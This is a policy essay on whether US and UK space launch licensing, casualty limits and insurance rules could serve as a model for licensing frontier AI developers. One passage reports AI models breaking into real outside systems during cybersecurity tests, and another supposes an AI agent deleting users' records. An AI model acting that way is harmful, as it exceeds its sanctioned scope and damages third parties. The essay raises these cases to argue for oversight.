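# Commercial space launch licensing as a model for licensing frontier AI developers

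## Why private rocket launches are licensed, and who proposes the same for AI

In the United States and the United Kingdom, a private company needs a government licence to launch a space vehicle or return one to Earth. The company must insure against harm to third parties, such as people living under the flight path, and the government covers part of any loss above a set amount. A handful of writers and executives have pointed to all or part of this arrangement as a model for regulating frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

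### The treaties

The rules go back to a Cold War dispute over whether private companies should be in space. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that states "solely and exclusively" carry out space activities. The American delegation wanted to allow companies, so it proposed instead that states take responsibility for launches and pay for any resulting damage. In *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, the space lawyer Laura Montgomery (2018) traces the final treaty text to this exchange. The Soviet Union accepted private actors, with governments liable for the damage they caused.

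Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear "international responsibility" for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body conducts them. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Article VII makes a state liable to other states for damage caused by a space object if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a claiming state must prove fault for damage in space, but not for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, where liability is absolute. The law firm Ashurst counts 100 states that have ratified the convention and points out two weaknesses. The convention's definition of damage does not appear to include economic harm, and its Claims Commission can bind the parties only if they agree to that.

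Lawyers disagree about how much Article VI requires of a state. The law professor Jack Wright Nelson sets out the two readings in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025). Traditionally, lawyers have held that a state is responsible for everything its nationals do in space, much as if the government had done it. A minority reads "national activities" as the activities of the nation itself. On that view, a state only has to authorize and supervise private ventures, and is responsible for their conduct only where the general rules of state responsibility attribute it to the state. Nelson thinks the two readings would lead to similar results in practice. For example, a government that authorized a company to test weapons on the Moon could be responsible under either.

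Montgomery argues that Article VI binds the United States but is not "self-executing" under American law, meaning that agencies and courts cannot apply it to a private company until Congress passes a statute putting it into effect. She relies on *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that the president could not enforce a United Nations Charter obligation on state courts without legislation. In her reading, the phrase "shall require authorization" likewise calls for future action, and Congress decides which activities need oversight and who provides it. If she is right, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, cannot keep a company out of space just because nobody supervises what it plans to do there.

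The FAA has acted as though it can refuse to license a launch when no agency would have authority over the payload in orbit. In a 1999 draft letter, it told INTRASPACE that it would not license the launch of the company's proposed nuclear-powered space tug for this reason. In 2016 it approved a lunar mission by Moon Express but warned that later missions might need new powers from Congress. The agency's best legal basis is a statute that lets it stop a payload that would jeopardize a foreign policy interest. Such an interest could include compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, but Montgomery does not think the statute is enough.

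None of this affects the launch licence itself, because Congress did legislate for launches. The practical implication for AI is that a legislature can license developers without waiting for a treaty.

### The American and British statutes

The US Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 made the Department of Transportation responsible for licensing private launches, which it now does through the Federal Aviation Administration's Office of Commercial Space Transportation (AST). Licensees had to buy as much liability insurance as the department thought necessary given US treaty obligations, and they remained liable without limit for damage beyond that amount. Four years later the department had not issued any launch licences, according to the FAA's *Liability Risk-Sharing Regime For U.S. Commercial Space Transportation* (2002).

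In hearings in 1987 and 1988, launch firms told Congress that they had to "bet the company" on each launch or stay out of the business. The government had previously bought launches as a customer and indemnified its contractors, promising to pay losses that would otherwise fall on them. Now the Air Force, whose launch ranges the firms needed, wanted them to take on all third-party liability. The firms' main competitor, the European company Arianespace, had state backing and had taken most of the commercial market after the Challenger accident grounded the Space Shuttle in 1986.

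Insurers were split on the bill. The broker Alexander & Alexander testified that launch liability was hard to cover privately, since there were too few launches for the law of large numbers to work and recent space losses had made underwriters wary. But some in the insurance trade objected to the proposed $500 million ceiling on compulsory cover, which they thought would stop the market from growing and leave taxpayers with more of the risk. The Reagan administration also opposed the bill, preferring a cap on non-economic damages and an insurance pool. Critics replied that a pool could not work with so few firms and only 20 to 30 internationally competed launches a year.

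Congress passed the amendments in November 1988 with the ceiling in place. The amendments also provided for the government to pay claims above the insurance, and set a five-year expiry date as a concession to the administration. Congress extended the scheme in 1992, 1999 and 2000.

The launch firms' strongest argument for indemnification was foreign competition, but there is little evidence for it. One witness, Joel Greenberg of Princeton Synergetics, testified that indemnification affected competitiveness only as part of a larger package of state support. Fourteen years later, the Federal Aviation Administration found that it could not quantify how much the scheme mattered for competitiveness, though it thought removing it might be destabilizing.

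Britain later passed the Space Industry Act 2018 to regulate launches from British soil, which were a new business. Its Outer Space Act 1986 already covered the space activities of British firms. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) is the regulator, and launching without a licence is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. Under section 36, the operator must repay the government for claims against it. The UK Government's *Guidance on liabilities under the Space Industry Act 2018* explains that the state passes this liability on because it is ultimately liable under the treaties.

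Section 34 goes further than the treaties require by making operators strictly liable to people in the UK, who can claim without proving fault. Ministers wanted the British public to have the same right the Liability Convention gives foreigners. American federal law had no such rule when the Federal Aviation Administration studied the matter in 2002. The agency warned that if Congress declared launches an "ultrahazardous activity", a label that often goes with strict liability, insurance premiums would probably rise and reinsurers would leave.

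The 2018 Act allowed the regulator to cap what an operator must repay but did not require it to. In the Commons debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), the member who moved the amending bill said investment depended on legal certainty about a cap. European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight* reports that the amending Act, which took effect on 18 February 2026, requires licences to contain one.

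### The bargain in three parts

Under these statutes, the company submits to review and buys insurance, and in return the state limits how much a disaster can cost the company.

| Part | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The FAA, through AST, must approve the launch | The CAA must approve the launch |
| Insurance | The amount follows the maximum probable loss (MPL), the largest loss the FAA reasonably expects from that launch, up to a ceiling | The amount follows a modelled insurance requirement (MIR), a figure for the particular mission |
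| State cover | The government may pay third-party claims above the insurance, up to a limit and if Congress votes the money | An indemnity limit in the licence caps what the operator must repay the government |

The US government offers to pay claims above a set amount, while the UK government gives up its right to recover money above a set amount. Either arrangement can serve as a government backstop, meaning state money committed in advance for losses beyond private insurance, although the American one still depends on a vote in Congress after the accident. Both countries also use reciprocal waivers, in which launch participants agree to bear their own losses and not sue each other. This leaves more of the insurance to cover claims by outsiders.

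### Who proposes it for AI

Few texts argue for the launch model specifically. Most proposals on AI liability start from nuclear power, as Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) does. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Tran looks for lessons in vaccine injury schemes, finance, nuclear energy and environmental law, but not in space law. Other work, such as *Space AI* (2025), applies space law to AI on board spacecraft, but it concerns liability for accidents caused by a satellite's software and has little to do with licensing the companies that train models.

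*Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a post by SWK on the Effective Altruism Forum, surveys industries that are already required to insure against catastrophic risks, including space launch, nuclear power, aviation and anti-terrorism technology. SWK calls a similar requirement for AI labs an "interesting prospect" and summarizes the American launch scheme accurately, but does not argue that launch is a better model for AI than the other industries. SWK describes the work as very high-level research.

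In a 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, called for government oversight of AI and compared it to the regulation he already faced with cars and rockets. "You can't just willy-nilly shoot rockets off," he said, according to the Observer-Reporter, adding that a launch licence takes approval from perhaps half a dozen federal agencies or more. He proposed an AI agency that would begin by collecting ideas for rules from the industry, but did not mention insurance or government cover for losses.

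By July 2026 Musk wanted much lighter oversight. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he would give competitors a week or two of early access to each new model. The government would act only if one company flagged a security problem that another was failing to address. His reason was that officials who do not work at the frontier of AI would struggle to judge whether a model should be released. One could say much the same of officials who do not build rockets, but he had not drawn that conclusion in 2023. He also has more at stake now that his AI company, xAI, is part of SpaceX. The same firm holds launch licences and trains frontier models, so a legislature that copied launch law for AI would put it under both regimes.

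The most explicit proposal, Manifund's *Making AI Labs Accountable*, is also the least developed. It is an undated application on a grant-funding site, from a lawyer who works on compliance with the EU's AI Act. It calls commercial space law "structurally isomorphic" to frontier AI and asks for $28,000 to write a 40-page report, the first stage of a year's work. The project's page shows neither a grant nor a finished report. The application proposes borrowing liability rules, mandatory insurance, fiduciary duties, audit rights in contracts and supply-chain governance. It leaves out the launch licence and the state cover, the two parts that need a government.

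Other recent proposals are less like launch licensing than they sound. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in June 2026 for "FAA-style" testing, but according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*, his comparison was with airplanes. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory review before a model's release, but not the other parts of the launch regime. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make frontier developers strictly liable on the ground that their work is ultra-hazardous, a label the FAA study advised against using for launches. None of the people who cite rocket launches asks the state to cover AI losses.

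### Jurisdiction, and who owes what to whom

The Manifund applicant prefers space law to aviation or nuclear power as a model because of jurisdiction. Airlines and reactors have physical assets under a clear national authority. The applicant argues that space companies and AI labs both operate where no state clearly has authority, which lets them escape liability.

National rules on launch licensing overlap rather than leave a gap. A rocket takes off from a pad in some country, and that country can license the launch. Britain's Space Industry Act 2018 covers every launch from the UK, and its Outer Space Act 1986 covers British companies that buy launches abroad. American law covers launches from US territory and launches by US firms elsewhere. If a British company puts its satellite on an American rocket in Florida, the FAA licenses the launch and Britain licenses the purchase. If debris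 then hits a third country, that country may well have a claim against both governments.

The claim is stronger for activity in orbit. No state has sovereignty there, and the central issue in the INTRASPACE letter was that no American agency had authority over the tug. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulating Outer Space* (2023) notes that the United States has no single space statute or regulator. The Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) considers the treaty regime ill-equipped for the present boom. The "six decades of negotiated solutions" that the applicant hopes to draw on are therefore less complete than the phrase suggests. But the gaps in orbital law mostly concern space tugs and lunar habitats, while the insurance and state cover that someone might want to copy are part of launch law.

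AI developers are also easy to find, since they have offices, staff and data centres, and a state that hosts them can license them by ordinary statute. It is unclear how a victim abroad would recover compensation. Tran cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely tied him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised the question of which court would hear it and under whose law. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on Meta's Llama models and gives people false advice. The local firm can probably be held to account at home, while Meta's responsibility is unsettled. Under the space treaties, a victim's government can claim directly from the launching state, but no treaty makes a state liable in that way for its AI companies.

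This difference matters more than the one about jurisdiction because it removes a financial motive for licensing. A government that licenses launches is protecting its own treasury. The Federal Aviation Administration study notes that the licensee's insurance also covers the US government, so taxpayers pay nothing toward the treaty obligations up to the insured amount. A government that leaves AI developers unregulated faces no comparable liability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, but concedes that human rights law does not bind the developers directly. Even if courts accepted the argument, a duty to regulate would be much weaker than the launching state's automatic duty to pay for damage on the ground.

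A legislature that wants to apply the launch model to AI therefore needs domestic reasons for doing so. Britain's section 34 shows that this is possible, since Parliament gave its own residents a right to compensation that no treaty required. The US government cover is a weaker precedent, because Congress added it to get a stalled industry moving, and frontier AI has not stalled. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models within about a month in the summer of 2026.

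## What a launch licence checks, and what an AI licence would have to check

Before a rocket company can apply for an American licence, it has to discuss with the FAA what the licence will cover and settle how it plans to show that it meets each rule. Some companies say these talks last for years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). Once the FAA accepts an application as complete enough to assess, it has 180 days to approve or deny it. The FAA can pause this period while it waits for missing information, and it must tell two congressional committees when it misses the deadline.

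AST then carries out five reviews. In the main one, the safety review, it examines the applicant's safety organization and its calculations of the danger to the public. In the policy review, it asks other agencies, including the Departments of Defense and State, whether the launch would harm national security, foreign policy or treaty obligations. In the payload review, it checks the cargo for similar risks, unless the cargo belongs to the US government or another agency already regulates it. AST also requires the company to show that it can pay for the maximum probable loss, usually by buying insurance, and assesses the launch's environmental effects. Separately, the company must agree with the FAA's air traffic organization on procedures for keeping aircraft clear.

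One licence can cover many launches of the same family of vehicles, from several sites. AST can suspend or revoke a licence if the company does not substantially comply with the rules, or if public safety or national security requires it. AST can also fine a company up to $100,000 per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. In 2024 it proposed fines of $633,009 against SpaceX over two launches in 2023.

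### The casualty limits

The safety review has a numerical standard. These are the main limits for a launch in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*:

| Who is at risk | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 × 10⁻⁶ probability of becoming a casualty |
| Workers at neighbouring launch operations, as a whole | 2 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties |
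| Any one of those workers | 1 × 10⁻⁵ probability of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 × 10⁻⁶ probability of a hit by dangerous debris |

A casualty is a death or serious injury. To get the expected number, the operator lists the ways the flight could go wrong, multiplies the probability of each by the number of casualties it would cause on average, and adds up the results:

E = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

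The limit for the public is one expected casualty per 10,000 launches. US companies made 154 launches in 2024. If each had carried the maximum permitted risk, the expected total for the year would have been 0.0154 casualties, or about one every 65 years at that rate.

However, this average is the same for a one-in-10,000 chance of a single casualty as for a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred. The regulation therefore has a second test, which assumes that the failure has already happened. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 1 × 10⁻³ expected casualties in areas the operator does not control, the operator needs either a way to abort the flight or a vehicle of demonstrated reliability. Suppose a rocket has a 1% chance of a failure that would cause 0.005 casualties on average. Its overall average is 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the limit, but the operator still needs one of the two safeguards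 because 0.005 exceeds 1 × 10⁻³.

The operator must support these figures with accurate data and statistically valid methods. The results must be at least as cautious as those from earlier accidents and tests.

### Rules about results

The limits are in Part 450, which took effect in 2021 and replaced four older sets of regulations. The old rules for expendable rockets prescribed methods in detail, and many of those methods had become outdated as technology changed. Part 450 is performance-based, meaning it mostly sets the required result and lets the company propose how to reach it. The FAA publishes guidance on methods it will accept, but a company may argue for another. All licensing has come under Part 450 since March 2026, according to the FAA.

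This flexibility makes the regulator's job harder, because its staff have to judge methods they have not seen before. In 2023 a working group of the FAA's industry advisory committee complained that AST lacked the expertise to do this, and that it therefore asked companies for far more detail in formats it already knew.

A launch licence protects bystanders. AST does not check whether the rocket will reach orbit, and Congress has barred it until 2028 from making most rules for the safety of people on board. Passengers fly at their own risk after the company tells them about the dangers. An AI licence on this pattern would protect third parties, while customers would rely on contract and consumer law.

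### The British process

In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority asks for a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the operator has found the hazards and controlled them. The Space Industry Act 2018 requires risks to the public to be both acceptable and as low as reasonably practicable. The operator must therefore keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth, whereas under a fixed limit it could stop once it met the limit. Spaceports, range controllers and satellite operators need their own licences.

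The first launch under the Act took place on 9 January 2023, when a converted Boeing 747 flew out of Cornwall and released a Virgin Orbit rocket over the Atlantic. A dislodged fuel filter caused the rocket's second stage to fail, and nine satellites were lost, but nobody was hurt. The CAA had issued the launch licence less than three weeks earlier. As an American company, Virgin Orbit also needed an FAA licence. Satellite firms complained to a Commons committee that the CAA was too slow. Virgin Orbit filed for bankruptcy that April. The CAA's safety review covered risks to the public, not the success of the mission, so the failure does not show that the review was wrong. The more useful lesson for AI is that a company may need several licences from two regulators for a single launch.

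### How the American system has worked

No FAA-licensed launch is known to have killed or seriously injured a member of the public. The agency had licensed about 676 launches and re-entries by the end of fiscal year 2023. Even if every flight had been at the risk limit of one expected casualty per 10,000 launches, a clean record over that many flights would be likely, so the record cannot show whether the true risk is at the limit or well below it.

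Companies mostly complain about delay. By June 2025 AST had denied one application under Part 450 and issued eight licences, two of which took longer than 180 days. Dave Cavossa, president of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, an industry group, told Congress that the earlier talks were "an endless back-and-forth process". FAA officials blamed incomplete applications and unfamiliar rules, and pointed to Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, which got its licence in 114 days. Both sides could be right, because the official count of days leaves out the earlier talks.

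AST is also short of staff. A SpaceX vice president, William Gerstenmaier, asked the Senate in 2023 to double the office's funding. Companies rarely lobby for a bigger regulator, but an understaffed licensing office delays the companies it licenses. Former officials have suggested charging fees, which many in the industry oppose.

The 1984 Act tells the Department of Transportation to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches and also to protect the public. AST has to do both. In 2026 the department put more weight on promotion:

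- In July the FAA proposed to waive requirements under 13 federal laws for space licences. The statute allows this only where a requirement is not needed to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026) presents the plan as a way to remove unnecessary environmental requirements. Environmental groups object to the likely damage, and aviation safety advocates worry about debris and disrupted flights, FLYING reports. Public comments closed on 31 August, according to Adams and Reese's *All Systems Go*.
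- In October the FAA proposed five further rules. They would combine three safety analyses into one submission and give companies more ways to show an equivalent level of safety. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* promises to maintain safety standards while it aims to "supercharge American space dominance".

None of the changes the department lists would raise the casualty limits. The risk is that the office that decides whether an alternative method is safe enough also has a duty to promote launches, and its decision is hard for outsiders to check.

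### Starship over the Turks and Caicos

On 16 January 2025, SpaceX's Starship broke up on its seventh test flight and dropped debris on and around the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory. The FAA held or diverted aircraft, and it received one report of minor damage to a vehicle and none of injuries. It grounded Starship and ordered SpaceX to investigate under FAA supervision. The FAA cleared the next flight on 28 February, while the investigation was still open. That Starship broke up too, on 6 March. The agency closed the first investigation at the end of March, after SpaceX identified 11 corrective actions.

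Britain could have brought a claim under the Liability Convention, but none appears to have become public. The episode shows that a company can lose one rocket after another and still comply with its launch licence, because the rules limit the chance that debris hurts someone. But critics of the FAA's double duty could reasonably point out that it cleared a second flight before the investigation of the first failure had ended.

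### Which event is the AI "launch"

A rocket's obvious moment of danger is its launch. For AI, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) identifies three stages at which a government could require a licence: assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. Smith warns that licensing only deployment would come too late for some risks, such as a rival state stealing an unreleased model from a poorly secured data centre.

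Events in 2026 added a stronger reason for licensing to cover tests as well as release. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. A licence needed only for release would not have covered these tests.

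An American launch licence takes effect before ignition, when preparations at the launch site become hazardous to the public. Similarly, an AI licence could take effect when a developer first gives a model tools that could affect outside systems, even in a test. Training would still need security rules because the model could be stolen.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, roughly as flight abort ends a rocket's flight. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall the copies. A regulator that accepted shutdown as a safeguard for a hosted model would have to ask for much stronger evidence before letting the developer publish the weights.

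### What could replace the casualty figure

Nobody can yet calculate an AI model's expected casualties to the FAA's standard of evidence. A launch operator knows the rocket's path and the population beneath it, and can draw on records of decades of launch failures. An AI developer would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse a model, how many will succeed, what they will do and how they will adapt to its safeguards. Smith describes the science of AI evaluation as "very much in its infancy".

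Legislators have used computing power as a stand-in for capability. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in the same month as the veto, almost certainly fell below that threshold yet beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Even an accurate computing threshold only identifies which models to examine, not which of them are safe.

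The second launch test, which assumes the failure, would be easier to adapt. An evaluator could suppose that a model's safeguards have failed and measure how much the model then helps with a task such as attacking a power grid. If it helped more than a set amount, the developer would need strong containment or would be refused a licence. This avoids estimating how often safeguards fail, though someone still has to set the limit. A regulator could instead use the British test and ask whether a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, which doesn't require agreeing on a number first. But what counts as "reasonable" would depend heavily on what the leading developers already do.

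### Licensing the company or the activity

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company. For example, the rules could apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which is easier to measure than the properties of a model. They compare AI to banking, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug does not usually change after it leaves the factory. Some dangers, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages the safety systems, do not come from any single model. Their argument is about whom the rules should cover, and they take no position on licensing.

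The launch licence regulates both the activity and the company's organization. Launching triggers the requirement, so a start-up with one small rocket needs a licence just as SpaceX does. Part 450 also requires each operator to have a safety official with direct access to the mission director, who must address all of that official's concerns. After a flight, the company must deal with any anomaly that matters to public safety before the vehicle flies again.

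A spending trigger would spare small developers, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as an advantage. But it would also miss a small developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, and they expect training to become more efficient. The launch rule has no such gap, but it works because few people try to launch rockets and nobody does so by accident. An equivalent AI rule would need to define the dangerous activity, which would bring back the measurement problem. The most workable combination may be a company licence for the largest developers plus a rule, applying to everyone, for specific acts such as publishing the weights of a very capable model.

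### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment has not blocked launch licensing, but it could limit model licensing. Courts are suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that requires official permission before someone speaks. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, challenged export rules that required a licence to share his encryption program. A district court held that source code was speech, as Lawfare recounts. The case ended without a Supreme Court ruling.

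Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, since engineers write and discuss them, but not weights, which instruct a machine and can't be read by a human as an argument. One Lawfare essay argues instead that language models are "pure speech", so the government would have to meet strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's output is not well understood as one person's message to another. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but would still build speech protections into any licence for weights.

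Mark and Scher list the protections that would apply if courts treated the licence as a restraint on speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A copy of the launch licence would have trouble meeting two of these, because the launch applicant has to prove that the flight is safe and the talks before an application have no deadline. Mark and Scher add that a court might not require these protections if it found the rules content-neutral, and that courts have often upheld regulation of what software does. Tests for bioweapon instructions would be harder to present as content-neutral, though Mark and Scher think such tests could survive strict scrutiny on national security grounds.

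They also conclude that an agency would need new authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court expects clear legislation on questions of major importance. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path for federal rules on models with public weights.

### American AI licensing in 2026

The federal government has begun to control releases without a licensing statute. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access to frontier models. The final order allows for 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Lawfare. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing.

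Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, twelve days after the limited one.

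Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He made the case in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, where he conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to the secrecy, because the administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and so could favour one company or political party without anyone knowing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as involuntary pre-approval in practice.

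A launch applicant knows the limits it must meet, how long the agency has to decide and which law the agency is applying. An AI developer in 2026 can learn of the government's objections only after releasing a model. The new system is much faster than AST, but twelve days is less impressive when nobody outside knows what the officials checked.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed under the Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline. An auditor's report could supply evidence for a licence, but the Accord does not create a licence.

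Only Congress can turn these arrangements into a law like the one for launches. Conner describes two bills introduced by August, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to do this. He wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and suggests that Congress might be able to override its use.

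## How launch insurance is set, and whether AI risk can be insured the same way

Most launch companies meet the financial requirement by buying liability insurance, though the FAA also accepts other security, such as cash in an account. The FAA bases the required amount on the maximum probable loss (MPL). eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines this as the greatest loss from injury or property damage that is "reasonably expected to result" from the launch.

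A loss to third parties counts as "reasonably expected" if its probability is at least one in 10 million. The threshold is one in 100,000 for losses to government property, government staff involved in the launch, and workers at neighbouring launch operations.

Congress limited how much insurance the FAA can demand. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, caps it at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for government property, or at the most the world market offers at "reasonable cost" if that is less.

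### An invented launch

Suppose the FAA's modelling of a launch gave these results. The figures are made up.

| Third-party losses of at least | Probability |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| $40 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $150 million | 1 in 10 million |
| $900 million | 1 in 100 million |

The MPL is the largest amount L for which

P(loss ≥ L) ≥ 1/10,000,000.

A $150 million loss just meets this test, while a $900 million loss is ten times too unlikely. If the probability falls steadily between those two amounts, no loss above $150 million meets the test. The MPL is therefore $150 million, and because that is below the $500 million ceiling, the company must insure for the full $150 million. If the probability of a $900 million loss had been one in 10 million, the MPL would have been $900 million, but the company would have needed only $500 million of cover.

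To fill in a real table, the FAA lists the ways the launch could fail and maps the people and buildings that debris could reach. It then simulates many accidents, counts $3 million for each person killed or seriously injured, and adds the property damage. Casualties determine about 80% of the third-party requirements for the flight itself. If the invented MPL of $150 million consisted entirely of casualties, it would represent 50 people killed or seriously injured.

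The policy must protect the launch company, its customers, the government and all their contractors. It must last for at least 30 days after an orbital launch. The insurer must pay even if the launch company goes bankrupt or never paid the premium.

### Criticism of the American method

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has questioned the calculation since 2012. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* reported that the FAA had used the same method since 1988 and had never asked outside risk modellers to review it. At the time, the average insurance requirement was $99 million, and companies paid premiums of about 1% of the amount insured.

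The FAA's own contractors later found errors, described in GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017). The casualty estimates were probably too high because they assumed an unrealistic accident. The property estimates were too high for some launches and too low for others. The figure of $3 million per casualty dated from the 1980s and was probably too low.

In April 2016 the FAA began simulating a range of accidents and reduced the factor it used for property damage. Both changes tended to lower the insurance requirement. But the FAA kept its estimate of $3 million per casualty, which was the error most likely to leave taxpayers with too much of the risk. In 2021 officials told GAO that the figure should rise to $5 million, yet the FAA was still using $3 million in 2024.

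GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) added that the FAA had changed its method without reconsidering the probability thresholds, so it could not be sure that companies were buying the right amount of insurance. By May 2026, the FAA had completed one of the report's four recommendations, choosing a preferred modelling tool for all launches.

The FAA set the threshold at one in 10 million so that launches would require insurance. In 1996 it estimated that a launch from a federal site had at most about a one-in-a-million chance of hurting a third party. With a threshold of one in a million, the maximum probable loss (MPL) would have been zero and nobody would have needed insurance, which the FAA did not think Congress wanted.

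An advisory committee made up mostly of launch companies, insurers and industry groups objects to this reasoning. In the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), it recommends moving the threshold to one in a million, which would set the requirement for the invented launch between $40 million and $150 million. It cites the industry's clean safety record, but there have been far too few launches to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-10-million risk.

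The committee also wants to keep the figure of $3 million per casualty, although it cites an average of $5.2 million per death in settlements for light aircraft and similar accidents. Its request for openness is easier to support, because the FAA refused to show the committee the full technical reports behind the agency's modelling software, so companies cannot check the figure that determines how much insurance they must buy. The regulation still had the old threshold in August 2026.

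### The British amounts

Britain's modelled insurance requirement (MIR) works similarly. The UK government's 2020 consultation *Unlocking commercial spaceflight for the UK* proposed the American threshold of one in 10 million. Officials rejected one in a million because it would have left the government paying for more accidents, and they considered one in 100 million too cautious.

The main difference between the UK and US requirements is the assumed cost of an injury or death. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on insurance requirements and liabilities under the Space Industry Act 2018* (2025) uses £221,000 per death and £199,000 per injury, based on average compensation in the UK. It adds £1,843 per square metre of damaged buildings, £1.95 per square metre of farmland and a flat £250,000 for environmental damage. At these rates, 50 deaths would require about £11 million of insurance,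 compared with $150 million in the United States.

According to the consultation, ministers preferred low values because higher ones would have doubled the insurance that companies had to buy while barely changing the government's expected cost per launch. A court could award victims more than these averages, but the company's liability normally stops at the insured amount.

The three British launch licences show how widely the requirement can vary:

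- Virgin Orbit had to insure for $250 million, according to Civil Aviation Authority's *Spaceflight Operator Licence for Launch of the Carrier Aircraft Cosmic Girl* (2022).
- Skyrora needs £10.5 million for its suborbital Skylark L rocket, according to Civil Aviation Authority's *Spaceflight Operator Licence for Launch of Skylark L* (2025).
- Rocket Factory Augsburg's liability is also capped at £10.5 million, European Spaceflight reports.

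The launch sites may explain part of the gap, since Virgin Orbit flew from Cornwall, while Skyrora's licence is for a flight almost due north from Shetland. Neither company's cap applies if the company is grossly negligent or causes the damage by breaking its licence conditions.

British companies can also see how the regulator values each kind of damage. They can submit their own modelling using the same values, and appeal if the regulator rejects it.

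### Who counts as a third party

American law excludes the launch company, its customers, the contractors of both, the crew and any passengers from its definition of a third party. The companies in this group sign the reciprocal waivers, which also make each one responsible for harm to its own employees. If a rocket explodes and destroys a satellite, the satellite's owner cannot sue the launch company or the supplier of a faulty valve, but can insure the satellite separately.

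Britain similarly limits who can claim under strict liability. Crew members, staff at the launch site and emergency workers on duty there cannot, though they can still sue in the ordinary way. The exclusion depends on what someone was doing at the time, so a launch worker whose house is hit by debris has the same claim as the neighbours.

This line would be much harder to draw for AI. A launch company's customers are mostly businesses that understand the risk and can insure against it. An AI developer's customers include members of the public, and many of the people a model harms would be its users. A user might follow dangerous medical advice, for example, or lose business records when an AI agent deletes them. If AI licensing copied the launch rules, these users could not claim on the compulsory insurance and would have waived their right to sue.

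Consumer law would prevent some of these waivers. The Civil Aviation Authority notes that the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars contracts from excluding liability to individuals for death or injury. Waivers would make more sense between businesses, such as the developer, its cloud provider and the companies that build products on its models. Individual users would keep their claims, but the insurer would have to cover claims from far more people than a launch insurer does.

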